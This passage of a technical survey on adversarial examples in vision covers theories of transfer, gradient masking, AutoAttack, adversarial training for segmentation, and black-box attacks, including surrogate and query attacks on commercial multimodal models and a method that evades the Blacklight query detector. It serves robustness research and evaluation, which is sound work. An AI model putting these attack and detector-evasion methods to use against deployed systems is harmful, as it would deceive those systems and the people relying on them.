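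To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained each of five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by attacks made on ResNet-50. This is what the theory predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

Transfer between tasks needs further explanation, because whether a feature is useful depends on the labels. A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs may not help an edge detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general these features are by comparing them across training methods, including self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels. For a perturbation made against an edge detector to also fool a classifier, both networks would have to rely on some of the same fragile patterns.

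### Shared cues and the texture test

Cosgrove and Yuille propose that networks trained for different tasks rely on the same edge cues. Convolutional networks learn edge-like filters in their first layers whatever their task, and later layers build on these filters. An attack that disrupts edge cues in the edge detector HED might therefore disrupt them in a classifier too. Unlike in the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, the shared cues can be ones that people also use, such as outlines.

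Comparing the ordinary ResNet50 with the one also trained on repainted photographs helps to show which cues matter. Ordinary ImageNet training encourages networks to rely on texture, while repainting replaces an object's texture but keeps its overall shape. The table shows both networks' accuracy in per cent on images altered to attack HED.

| Attack on HED | Ordinary training | With stylised images |
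|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Create edges, with random resizing | 35.0 | 48.8 |
| Suppress edges | 45.5 | 51.8 |
| Untargeted | 46.2 | 41.0 |

Of the three edge attacks, only the untargeted one does more harm to the network that relies more on shape. If edge attacks spread to classifiers simply because classifiers need outlines, that network should suffer more from all three. Cosgrove and Yuille conclude that the attacks that create or suppress edges mainly obscure texture, while the untargeted attack does more harm to shape.

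A weaker form of the shared-cue view could still be true. HED and the classifiers may share several cues, with the damage depending on which cues an attack disrupts and how much the classifier relies on them. This version is harder to test because Cosgrove and Yuille infer what each attack disrupts from the same accuracies they want to explain. Measuring the change in texture and shape separately, before running any classifier, would avoid this circularity.

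Part of the table also has a simpler explanation. The perturbations were large enough to see, and a network trained on many repainted photographs may be less affected by unusual surface patterns. That would not explain why the network did worse under the untargeted attack.

### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store information. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles, but a network can store more features if it lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, the network reads the strength of feature $j$ as

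$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one image. Suppose a thousand other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If ten of them are fully active, they typically shift the sum by about 0.16. An attacker who changes all thousand by 0.02, each in the direction that increases the sum, adds 1.0, which is as much as fully activating feature $j$. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixels.

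Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built an artificial task in which they could control how much features overlap. The input contains evidence for several classes. A linear network compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then must identify the class with the most evidence. PGD fooled these networks without changing the correct answer. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation budget they tried.

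They also report that PGD's perturbations closely matched the best direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because that direction is exactly the input gradient of a linear network's margin, so a gradient attack would follow it with or without superposition.

In the same task, transfer depended on how similarly two networks arranged their features. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that forced almost the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. Rotating an arrangement leaves the overlaps between features unchanged, so two networks can have the same weaknesses even if their individual units look unrelated.

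The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, then used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

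Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause. In small networks that store 100 features in 20 units, they found that more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

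Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. But activations that use fewer dimensions are also easier to rebuild, and Stevinson and colleagues associate fewer dimensions with more interference, so smaller errors could instead indicate more interference. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last stage of the network. Interference would produce this, but so might any attack that pushes activations far from their usual values.

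They also reinterpret the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. In their view, a new network learns about cats from the perturbations because these combine useful features that interfere with one another. Ilyas and colleagues think the faint pattern occurs in real photographs of cats, while on the superposition account it may be unrelated to cats except that a network stores the pattern and cats in overlapping directions. The deciding experiment would be to change the amount of superposition in an image classifier and see whether a new network still learns from its perturbations, but neither of the 2025 papers does this.

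Attacks on dense prediction networks are also harder to explain by superposition. A segmentation network for PASCAL VOC has only 21 classes and the edge detector HED has a single output, so neither has to represent many classes in a few dimensions, yet attacks defeat both. Superposition in their earlier layers, where both papers predict it, could still explain this, but neither paper tested dense prediction networks.

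### Three facts about transfer

Shuffling a perturbation removes most of its effect. This is consistent with all of these explanations, because each attributes the damage to a pattern that shuffling destroys. The result rules out only the idea that any disturbance of the same size would do as much damage.

The effect of a common backbone distinguishes these explanations better. Nothing about this effect follows from linearity or image size, because they concern the size of gradients rather than their direction. If every network used the same early visual cues, the backbone should hardly matter, so the shared-cue explanation fits the effect only if the cues differ somewhat between designs. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues allows for the effect because some designs learn more similar features than others.

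Superposition is consistent with transfer between two networks that start from the same trained weights, because they also start with the same overlaps between features. Xie and colleagues found that single perturbations hardly transferred between different backbones trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the data alone does not fix the arrangement of features there, unlike in the artificial task with 98% transfer. Transfer between networks that start from the same weights does not strongly support any of the explanations, since such networks will have similar gradients whatever the underlying cause.

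One-way transfer is the hardest to explain. Attacks on edge detectors damaged classifiers, but an attack on the classifier ResNet18 did not damage the edge detector HED. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the loss gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ of networks A and B. Under the linear approximation and a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, a perturbation made on A raises B's loss by $\epsilon\lVert g_B\rVert_2\cos\theta$, and one made on B raises A's loss by $\epsilon\lVert g_A\rVert_2\cos\theta$. Because the angle is the same in both directions, a one-way effect must come from gradients of different lengths, from differences in how the networks' scores change as the loss rises, or from a failure of the approximation.

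The shared-cue view can explain the asymmetry in transfer between HED and classifiers with an extra assumption. An attack on HED can disturb only what HED uses, which classifiers may use too, whereas an attack on a classifier can disturb later features that an edge detector does not need. The same reasoning applies to the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues. Superposition predicts transfer in both directions when two networks arrange their features alike, so it could explain the asymmetry only if the arrangements matched partially.

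The evidence for one-way transfer comes from a single classifier, whose perturbations may have transferred poorly to any network. One-way transfer is therefore too uncertain to count against any of the explanations.

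## How defended models hold up

A defence can shrink the input gradients that an attacker computes without correcting the network's errors, even if large gradients are what make the network vulnerable. Gradient attacks then fail and the model looks robust, although small harmful perturbations still exist.

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. If PGD fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, the classifier is robust on at most the other 60, and a better attack may lower that number.

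### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence seems to work because its gradients have become useless to the attacker. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it, so that 117 and 118 both become 112. Since a slight change in the input leaves the output the same, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD never change the image.

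Rounding pixel values to multiples of 16 does not remove the harmful perturbations. A value of 117 normally rounds to 112. With a budget of 8, an attacker can raise it to 125, which rounds to 128, so the network's input changes by 16. Lowering it to 109 has no effect, because 109 also rounds to 112. Each value can therefore move by 16 in one direction only, and that direction is harmful about half the time. Moving half the values by 16 raises the linearised loss as much as moving all of them by 8, so on average the rounding gives no protection.

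Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how to restore such an attack with a differentiable substitute. The attacker applies the real rounding $q$ on the forward pass and pretends on the backward pass that it returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x J(q(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z J(z)\Big|_{z=q(x)} .$$

If this gradient is positive for the pixel with value 117, a sign step of 8 raises the pixel to 125 and the network receives 128. Arnab and colleagues used the same method against JPEG compression. The substitute has to resemble the real operation, because a poor one can make a weak defence look strong.

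Extreme confidence can also mask gradients. In a two-class network, a margin of 2 between the scores gives the true class a probability of 88%. If a defence multiplies all scores by 100, the margin becomes 200 and the other class's probability drops to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, although the network makes the same decisions as before. An attacker can avoid this by using the margin as the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did.

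One warning sign of gradient masking is accuracy that stays high however large the budget. A big enough budget lets the attacker turn every image grey, so a working attack must eventually succeed. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, report that larger budgets eventually bring their attacked models' accuracy to zero, and conclude that the gradients are informative. This check catches defences like the rounding above, but a model that passes it could still mask its gradients at small budgets.

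### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Because different defences stop different attacks, testers combine several. The usual combination for classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which adapts its step size during the attack.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the margin between the logits. The loss divides this margin by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the scores by 100 has no effect on it.
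- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can still work when a defence masks them.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier withstands all four of its attacks on that image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 40 in a set of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 70. The classifier withstands each attack on 60 images, but it withstands both on only 30. AutoAttack also needs no tuning, which makes it harder for researchers to report good results from a badly configured attack. It does not adapt to the design of a defence, so testing an unusual defence still requires an attack built for it.

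### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of training images, engineers run a short PGD attack against the current weights, then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Training with a $k$-step attack takes $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, so seven steps take eight times as much. A short attack only approximates the inner maximum, and a network may learn to withstand that attack but not a longer one.

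RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models. The table lists the most robust model on each track. Its last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy defended models lose on average on unaltered images, compared with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture.

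| Dataset and limit | Models | Best model, unaltered | Best model, AutoAttack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, budget 8 | 38 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

These defences work, since attacks of this size leave ordinary classifiers with almost no correct answers. But the best ImageNet model still fails on 38% of images when the changes are small enough that many viewers would miss them. The L2 limit of 0.5 is a milder test than a budget of 8, because in a 32 by 32 colour image it allows a root-mean-square change of only 2.3 grey levels. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's features after training. The leaderboard lists no newer models, so it may understate what is possible in 2026.

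The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, defended models published in 2019 classified 62.6% of these images correctly on average, and those published in 2024 classified 77.4%. Better architectures probably account for part of the gain. The 8.5-point loss may also be an underestimate, because Bunzel used accuracies for ordinary models trained with older recipes, although improved recipes exist.

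Some of the larger losses that Bunzel reports are less reliable because they mix the effect of the defence with the effects of architecture and training data. In these comparisons, defended models score on average between 7.7 and 29.5 points lower than the best ordinary model on each dataset. Bunzel tried to exclude ordinary models trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet score is still the 91.0% achieved by CoCa, which learned from very large collections of captioned images.

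The CIFAR-100 comparison also seems to contain an error. Bunzel reports that the leading model, at 75.13% accuracy, is 20.21 points less accurate than an ordinary model of similar architecture, which implies 95.34% for the ordinary model. Bunzel gives the same accuracy for this architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The average loss of 17.5 points, which includes such approximate matches, is therefore probably too high.

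### Three losses for attacking segmentation

Segmentation has no robustness test as established as those for classification. SegPGD and CosPGD focus less than PGD does on pixels that are already misclassified, but Croce and colleagues found that tests using either attack still overestimate robustness, and they proposed three other losses.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. For a pixel whose true class has probability $p$, it works out as

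$$\ln 2+\tfrac12\big[p\ln p-(1+p)\ln(1+p)\big].$$

Unlike cross-entropy, the new loss can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Its derivative with respect to the true class's score has size $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{1+p}{p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class. This goes to zero as the network becomes sure of a wrong class. Under cross-entropy, a misclassified pixel with $p=0.02$ has a gradient almost ten times as large as a correctly classified one with $p=0.9$. Under the new loss, the two gradients are about equal, at 0.039 and 0.034.

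Like DAG, masked cross-entropy drops every misclassified pixel from the loss. This is a weakness of both, because those pixels can then return to their true class.

Balanced masked cross-entropy aims at mIoU instead of pixel accuracy. An attacker can't optimise mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on the whole test set. Croce and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels of a class,

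$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\ \le\ \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

and the right side is the network's accuracy on that class. To lower the average over classes, the loss divides each pixel's contribution by the number of training pixels in its class. If the training images contain 100 times as many background pixels as bird pixels, each bird pixel counts as much as 100 background pixels.

Each attack runs for 300 iterations, starting with a budget of 2ε and lowering it to 1.5ε and then ε. This avoids some of the points where a search confined to the final budget gets stuck. The ensemble, SEA, runs all three attacks. For pixel accuracy, it picks the most damaging attack for each image. For mIoU, it swaps attacks between images until no swap lowers the overall score.

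The next table shows how one adversarially trained network performed under attack on PASCAL VOC. Each entry gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent. Without an attack, the network scored 92.7 and 75.9.

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

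The attacks reduce accuracy by similar amounts at a budget of 4, the size used in training, but their results differ more as the network begins to fail. SEA uses three times as many iterations as CosPGD and SegPGD, but this explains little of its lead. Masked cross-entropy alone, with the same 300 iterations as those two, lowers accuracy to 31.5% at a budget of 12.

SEA has no counterpart to the gradient-free Square Attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. Croce and colleagues consider this unlikely for adversarially trained models.

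### Starting from a robust classifier

Engineers usually build a segmentation network on a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues instead used a backbone from an adversarially trained classifier, then continued adversarial training on the segmentation task. The table compares the two starting points on PASCAL VOC, using the same architecture for both and testing with SEA. The first three result columns give pixel accuracy in per cent.

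| Starting backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Unaltered | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | mIoU, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 35.1 |

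After 50 epochs of training with two attack steps, a network with a robust backbone is fairly robust, while one with an ordinary backbone fails completely. With six times as much training and five attack steps, the ordinary backbone does as well. On this dataset, the robust backbone therefore mainly saves computing time, and only for developers who can download one, since someone still has to train the robust classifier.

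On ADE20K, the network that started from the robust backbone withstood attack better than one trained equally long from an ordinary start. At an attack budget of 4, it scored 55.5% in pixel accuracy and 17.2% in mIoU, compared with 52.2% and 12.8% for the other network. The attack still cut its mIoU by almost half, from 31.7% on unaltered images.

Croce and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy for training, where the new attack losses brought no improvement. Ignoring badly misclassified pixels helps an attacker, but a network in training needs to learn from them.

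### Claims that did not survive

The earliest adversarially trained segmentation networks had seemed robust and almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found this suspicious because robust classifiers normally lose accuracy. They attacked 22 defended networks with ten methods at a budget of 8 and kept the most damaging result for each image. The ten included four losses from an earlier version of SEA, DAG with two step sizes, and two attacks of their own.

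Networks trained on half altered and half unaltered images had almost no robustness. A PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an early method of this kind, labelled 91.4% of PASCAL VOC pixels correctly on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. Croce and colleagues had already found that SEA reduced a DDC-AT network to 0.2% at a budget of only 2. Networks trained against SegPGD on the same mixture kept at most 0.2%. Halmosi and colleagues trained these networks themselves with the published code, because those trained by Gu and colleagues aren't public. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17.0% for theirs under 100 iterations of SegPGD.

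The measured robustness of DDC-AT depends heavily on the attack. On Cityscapes, a DDC-AT network had an average mIoU per image of 49.6% without an attack and 45.3% under DAG with the smaller step size, so it would have seemed robust if tested with this attack alone. One of the new attacks, which lowers the cosine similarity between the network's raw scores and the correct labels, reduced the same network's average mIoU per image to 0.6%.

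Training only on altered images made the networks somewhat robust but much worse at their task. A PSPNet trained this way against SegPGD labelled 79.1% of PASCAL VOC pixels correctly on unaltered images and 46.2% under attack. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in this dataset, so labelling every pixel "background" would score almost as well on the unaltered images. On the remaining pixels, the PSPNet's accuracy was 38.5% without an attack and 9.1% with one.

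The networks of Croce and colleagues did better, but Halmosi and colleagues found a weakness that doesn't show up in the usual scores. The standard mIoU pools each class's pixels over all images before dividing intersection by union. Suppose two photographs each contain a bird, one covering 90,000 pixels and the other 1,000, and the attack erases only the small one from the prediction. The pooled score for birds is still 90,000/91,000, or 99%, while the average of the two photographs' separate scores is 50%.

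For the smaller of the two networks from Croce and colleagues, the pooled mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8% under attack, and the per-image average fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the network stays accurate on large objects at the expense of small ones, and their example masks support this. But stray errors could also explain part of the drop in the per-image average, because their formula gives a class that is absent from an image a score of zero if the network assigns it even one pixel.

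Newer defences have not yet faced such tests. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train networks on an attack that starts with uncertain pixels and spreads to confident ones. Their best DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC had an mIoU of 39.9% under 10 steps of PGD and 26.6% under 20. More steps would probably lower the score further, so neither figure is a measure of robustness. The training loss also includes unaltered images, as did the loss for the networks that failed completely under the ten attacks.

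### What carries over from classification

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) is the broadest survey of segmentation networks under attack. It tests 76 trained segmentation networks on four datasets against PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and also tests 61 object detectors. At a budget of 8, almost all the segmentation networks failed completely, so they could not be ranked, and better accuracy on ordinary images did not help. The benchmark's supplement also discusses adversarially trained networks and concludes that such training can help but leaves a large gap.

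When the attacks limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, more accurate networks also appeared more robust, and large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept part of their score. This is weak evidence of practical robustness if the perturbations were as small as the figure captions indicate. The length listed for ADE20K is 8/255, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.01 grey levels in a 512 by 512 colour image.

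Adversarial training and the features of a robust classifier both carry over from classification to segmentation. The results look similar when measured by pixel accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 80% of its accuracy at a budget of 8, and the smaller segmentation network of Croce and colleagues keeps 77% of its pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC. But the segmentation network keeps only about 45% of its pooled mIoU and 18% of its average mIoU per image. Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a segmentation network can get most pixels right and still miss every small object.

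Training recipes carry over less well. Croce and colleagues note that two attack steps and 50 epochs are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but the same recipe left a segmentation network with an ordinary backbone at 2.6% accuracy. They also continued adversarial training in every case, so their results with robust backbones don't show that robustness survives ordinary training on a new task.

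### A defence added at test time

Adversarial training requires retraining the network, so some researchers look for defences that work on a finished one. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by a few pixels in each direction, compute the network's features for every shifted copy, shift the features back and average them:

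$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\phi\big(g_i(x)\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is a shift, φ is the part of the network that computes the features, and $A_i$ is the step that realigns them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 copies.

A perturbation depends on exact alignment with the network's grid, so its effects on the shifted copies should differ. If the 49 effects are uncorrelated, averaging reduces their typical size to a seventh. That assumption is plausible for a perturbation computed on the original network, but an attacker who knows about the defence can differentiate the average and search for a perturbation that affects all the copies in the same way.

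Lao and colleagues did try such adapted attacks on CIFAR-10. The defence was added to a ResNet-18 that had already undergone adversarial training.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.0% | 46.4% | 44.1% |
| With averaging, ordinary attack | 84.9% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| With averaging, adapted attack | 84.9% | 52.4% | not reported |

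The adapted PGD attack removes about a third of the gain. Ordinary AutoAttack does more damage, although Lao and colleagues call the adapted PGD attack the worst case. The defence's real benefit on this network is at most 5.7 points, but the exact figure is unknown without a test against an adapted AutoAttack.

They also argue that adapted attacks are impractical because memory use rises to 10.6 gigabytes for one ImageNet-sized image. This is a weak defence, because an attacker can first compute the average features without storing the intermediate steps, then backpropagate through one shifted copy at a time and add up the gradients. This gives the same gradient using roughly the memory of a single pass, though it takes longer.

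The tests cover six tasks, including segmentation, depth estimation and optical flow, which tracks motion between two images. The main text reports adapted attacks only for CIFAR-10, so the results on the other tasks come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Even these attacks largely succeed in segmentation. On Cityscapes with a budget of 8, averaging raised the mIoU from 0.4% to 2.3% under SegPGD and from 15.4% to 22.4% under CosPGD. CosPGD may have run poorly here, since it was the stronger of the two attacks in Agnihotri and colleagues' experiments.

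The main figures reported for other tasks depend on the metric. For depth estimation, Lao and colleagues report that averaging reverses 68.3% of the damage measured by squared relative error. Measured by root-mean-square error, it reverses 32.5% for the same network and only 7.0% for a larger one.

### Pose and edges

None of these benchmarks or defences covers human pose estimation or edge detection, so there is very little evidence that a defended network could withstand attacks on either task. The nearest results for edges come from Mao and colleagues and Ghamizi and colleagues, who tested networks trained on several tasks and disagree on whether an extra task helps. For pose, Shah and colleagues compared only undefended designs.

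A defence for either task would need unusually careful testing, because some parts of these systems, such as the cropping step in top-down pose estimation, already mask gradients. A heatmap network trained to withstand PGD on the squared error might still fail under Houdini.

A robust ImageNet backbone would be a natural starting point for both pose estimation and edge detection, since Shah and colleagues built their version of DeepPose on a pretrained ResNet-34, and HED is based on VGG16. Judging by the segmentation results, developers will probably need to continue adversarial training on the new task and test the trained model with several attacks that target the joints or edges directly.

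## Systems that reveal no gradients

Most commercial vision systems run on the company's own servers, so an outsider cannot compute their input gradients. Like gradient masking, this makes harmful perturbations harder to find but does not remove them. An attacker can still search for them with a surrogate (a different network whose weights are public) or with queries (images sent to the real system to observe its outputs).

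### What the two substitutes need

A surrogate model has to resemble the target closely enough for perturbations to transfer. The attacker doesn't need to query the target until the perturbation is finished, so query limits offer little protection. But the attacker can't tell in advance how closely the two models resemble each other.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports rounded success rates for perturbations sent to GPT-4o: 13% to 16% for those made on a single surrogate, 41% for two surrogates together, and 45% for four. In a separate test on image encoders, the success rate was 82% on a CLIP model but only 39% on InternViT, an encoder from a different family.

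Published transfer rates can overstate how often an attack works. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of images that fool the target among those that fool the surrogate. If 50 of 100 altered images fool the surrogate and 40 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 80%, although only 40 of the 100 images fool both models.

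Queries require a system that answers many similar requests. Even a bare label reveals something about the gradient. Suppose the decision boundary is flat near the image and its nearest point is at distance $R$. Along a direction at an angle θ to the gradient, the label changes at distance

$$r=\frac{R}{\cos\theta}.$$

If the label changes sooner in one direction than in another, the attacker knows that the first direction is closer to the gradient. Guessing directions blindly would take far too long, because a random pattern of signs on a 32 by 32 colour image reaches a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient only about once in 70 million tries. Practical attacks instead start from patterns that many networks are sensitive to.

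### Tests on commercial multimodal models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of the surrogate route in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They attacked 11 commercial models that answer in text about pictures. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked a second picture at random and altered the photograph within a budget of 16 until five public encoders gave the two images similar features.

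The commercial model then described the altered photograph and the second picture in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating of 0.5 or more out of 1 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent, alongside the best result from any earlier attack in the comparison.

| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
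| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

Almost none of these successes are due to chance, because the weakest attack in the comparison succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs across the first six models tested, so descriptions of unrelated pictures hardly ever reach a rating of 0.5. The threshold is fairly lenient, though, because a description that mentions both subjects might pass. Perturbations with a budget of 16 are also often visible, so the rates don't show that imperceptible ones would work as well.

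The GPT-5.6 models resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the other two families show no steady improvement. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models, but its attack alters the accompanying text as well as the picture.

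These tests mostly go through programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) instead used the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered panda as a dog, and an altered pizza in terms of elephants. Their descriptions of an altered bird only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. Because the examples were selected, they can't give a success rate, but they show that whatever processing the websites apply to uploads doesn't always remove the perturbation.

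### Attacks that see only the answer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested an attack on systems that return only their top label. With changes limited to about 13 grey levels, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 55% of ImageNet photographs within 50 queries, 92% within 500 and all of them within 3,000. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on about half the images within 1,000 queries.

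They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same budget. The success rate was 100% on Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, with an average of about 20 queries per success. The attack probably relied less on the services' answers than these rates suggest. In a second version of the attack, half the successes on Imagga took six queries or fewer. Six answers reveal very little about a gradient with many thousands of entries, so the starting pattern must have accounted for most of the successes.

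In the classification tests, any change of the top label counts as success. If the same rule applied to the services, a change from "dog" to "puppy" would also count. Random noise of the same size as the perturbations would have been a useful control.

The study also tested its attack on two tasks with more complex outputs, object detection and segmentation. Within 50 queries, the attack succeeded on 43.5% of images against the detector Faster R-CNN and 36.0% against the Segment Anything Model, compared with 17.0% and 4.5% for ADBA, an earlier query attack. These figures are shares of images on which the attack met a fixed objective, not losses of mAP or mIoU, so they aren't directly comparable with the white-box results. For human pose estimation, Mroczek and Kepski's random search also needed no gradients and did only moderate damage. None of these query tests covers edge detection.

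A company can try to spot query attacks by looking for runs of nearly identical images. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one such defence, Blacklight, detected 95% to 100% of the runs from older attacks but none from a randomised version of their own attack. That version still fooled a vision transformer on 43% of images within 100 queries.

### What compression and cameras remove

An attacker who uploads a file controls its pixel values, but the system may compress or resize the image before the network receives it. JPEG compression splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At quality 75, the usual table rounds the strength of the pattern that sets a block's average brightness in steps of 8, and that of the finest pattern in steps of about 50.

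In a patch of clear sky, a perturbation that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by its full budget of 8 typically adds a strength of about 8 to every pattern in a block, and compression rounds the finest patterns back to zero. A perturbation that raises the whole block by 8 adds 64 to the average term and survives intact. Compression therefore removes fine grain much better than broad patches. Resizing has a similar effect, since shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width reduces random changes of 8 to about 2.

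Jia and colleagues measured the effect of several such operations on six commercial models, using 100 of their image pairs.

| Processing before the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% |
| 16 levels per colour | 77.8% |
| Median of each 3 by 3 window | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained purifier | 58.7% |

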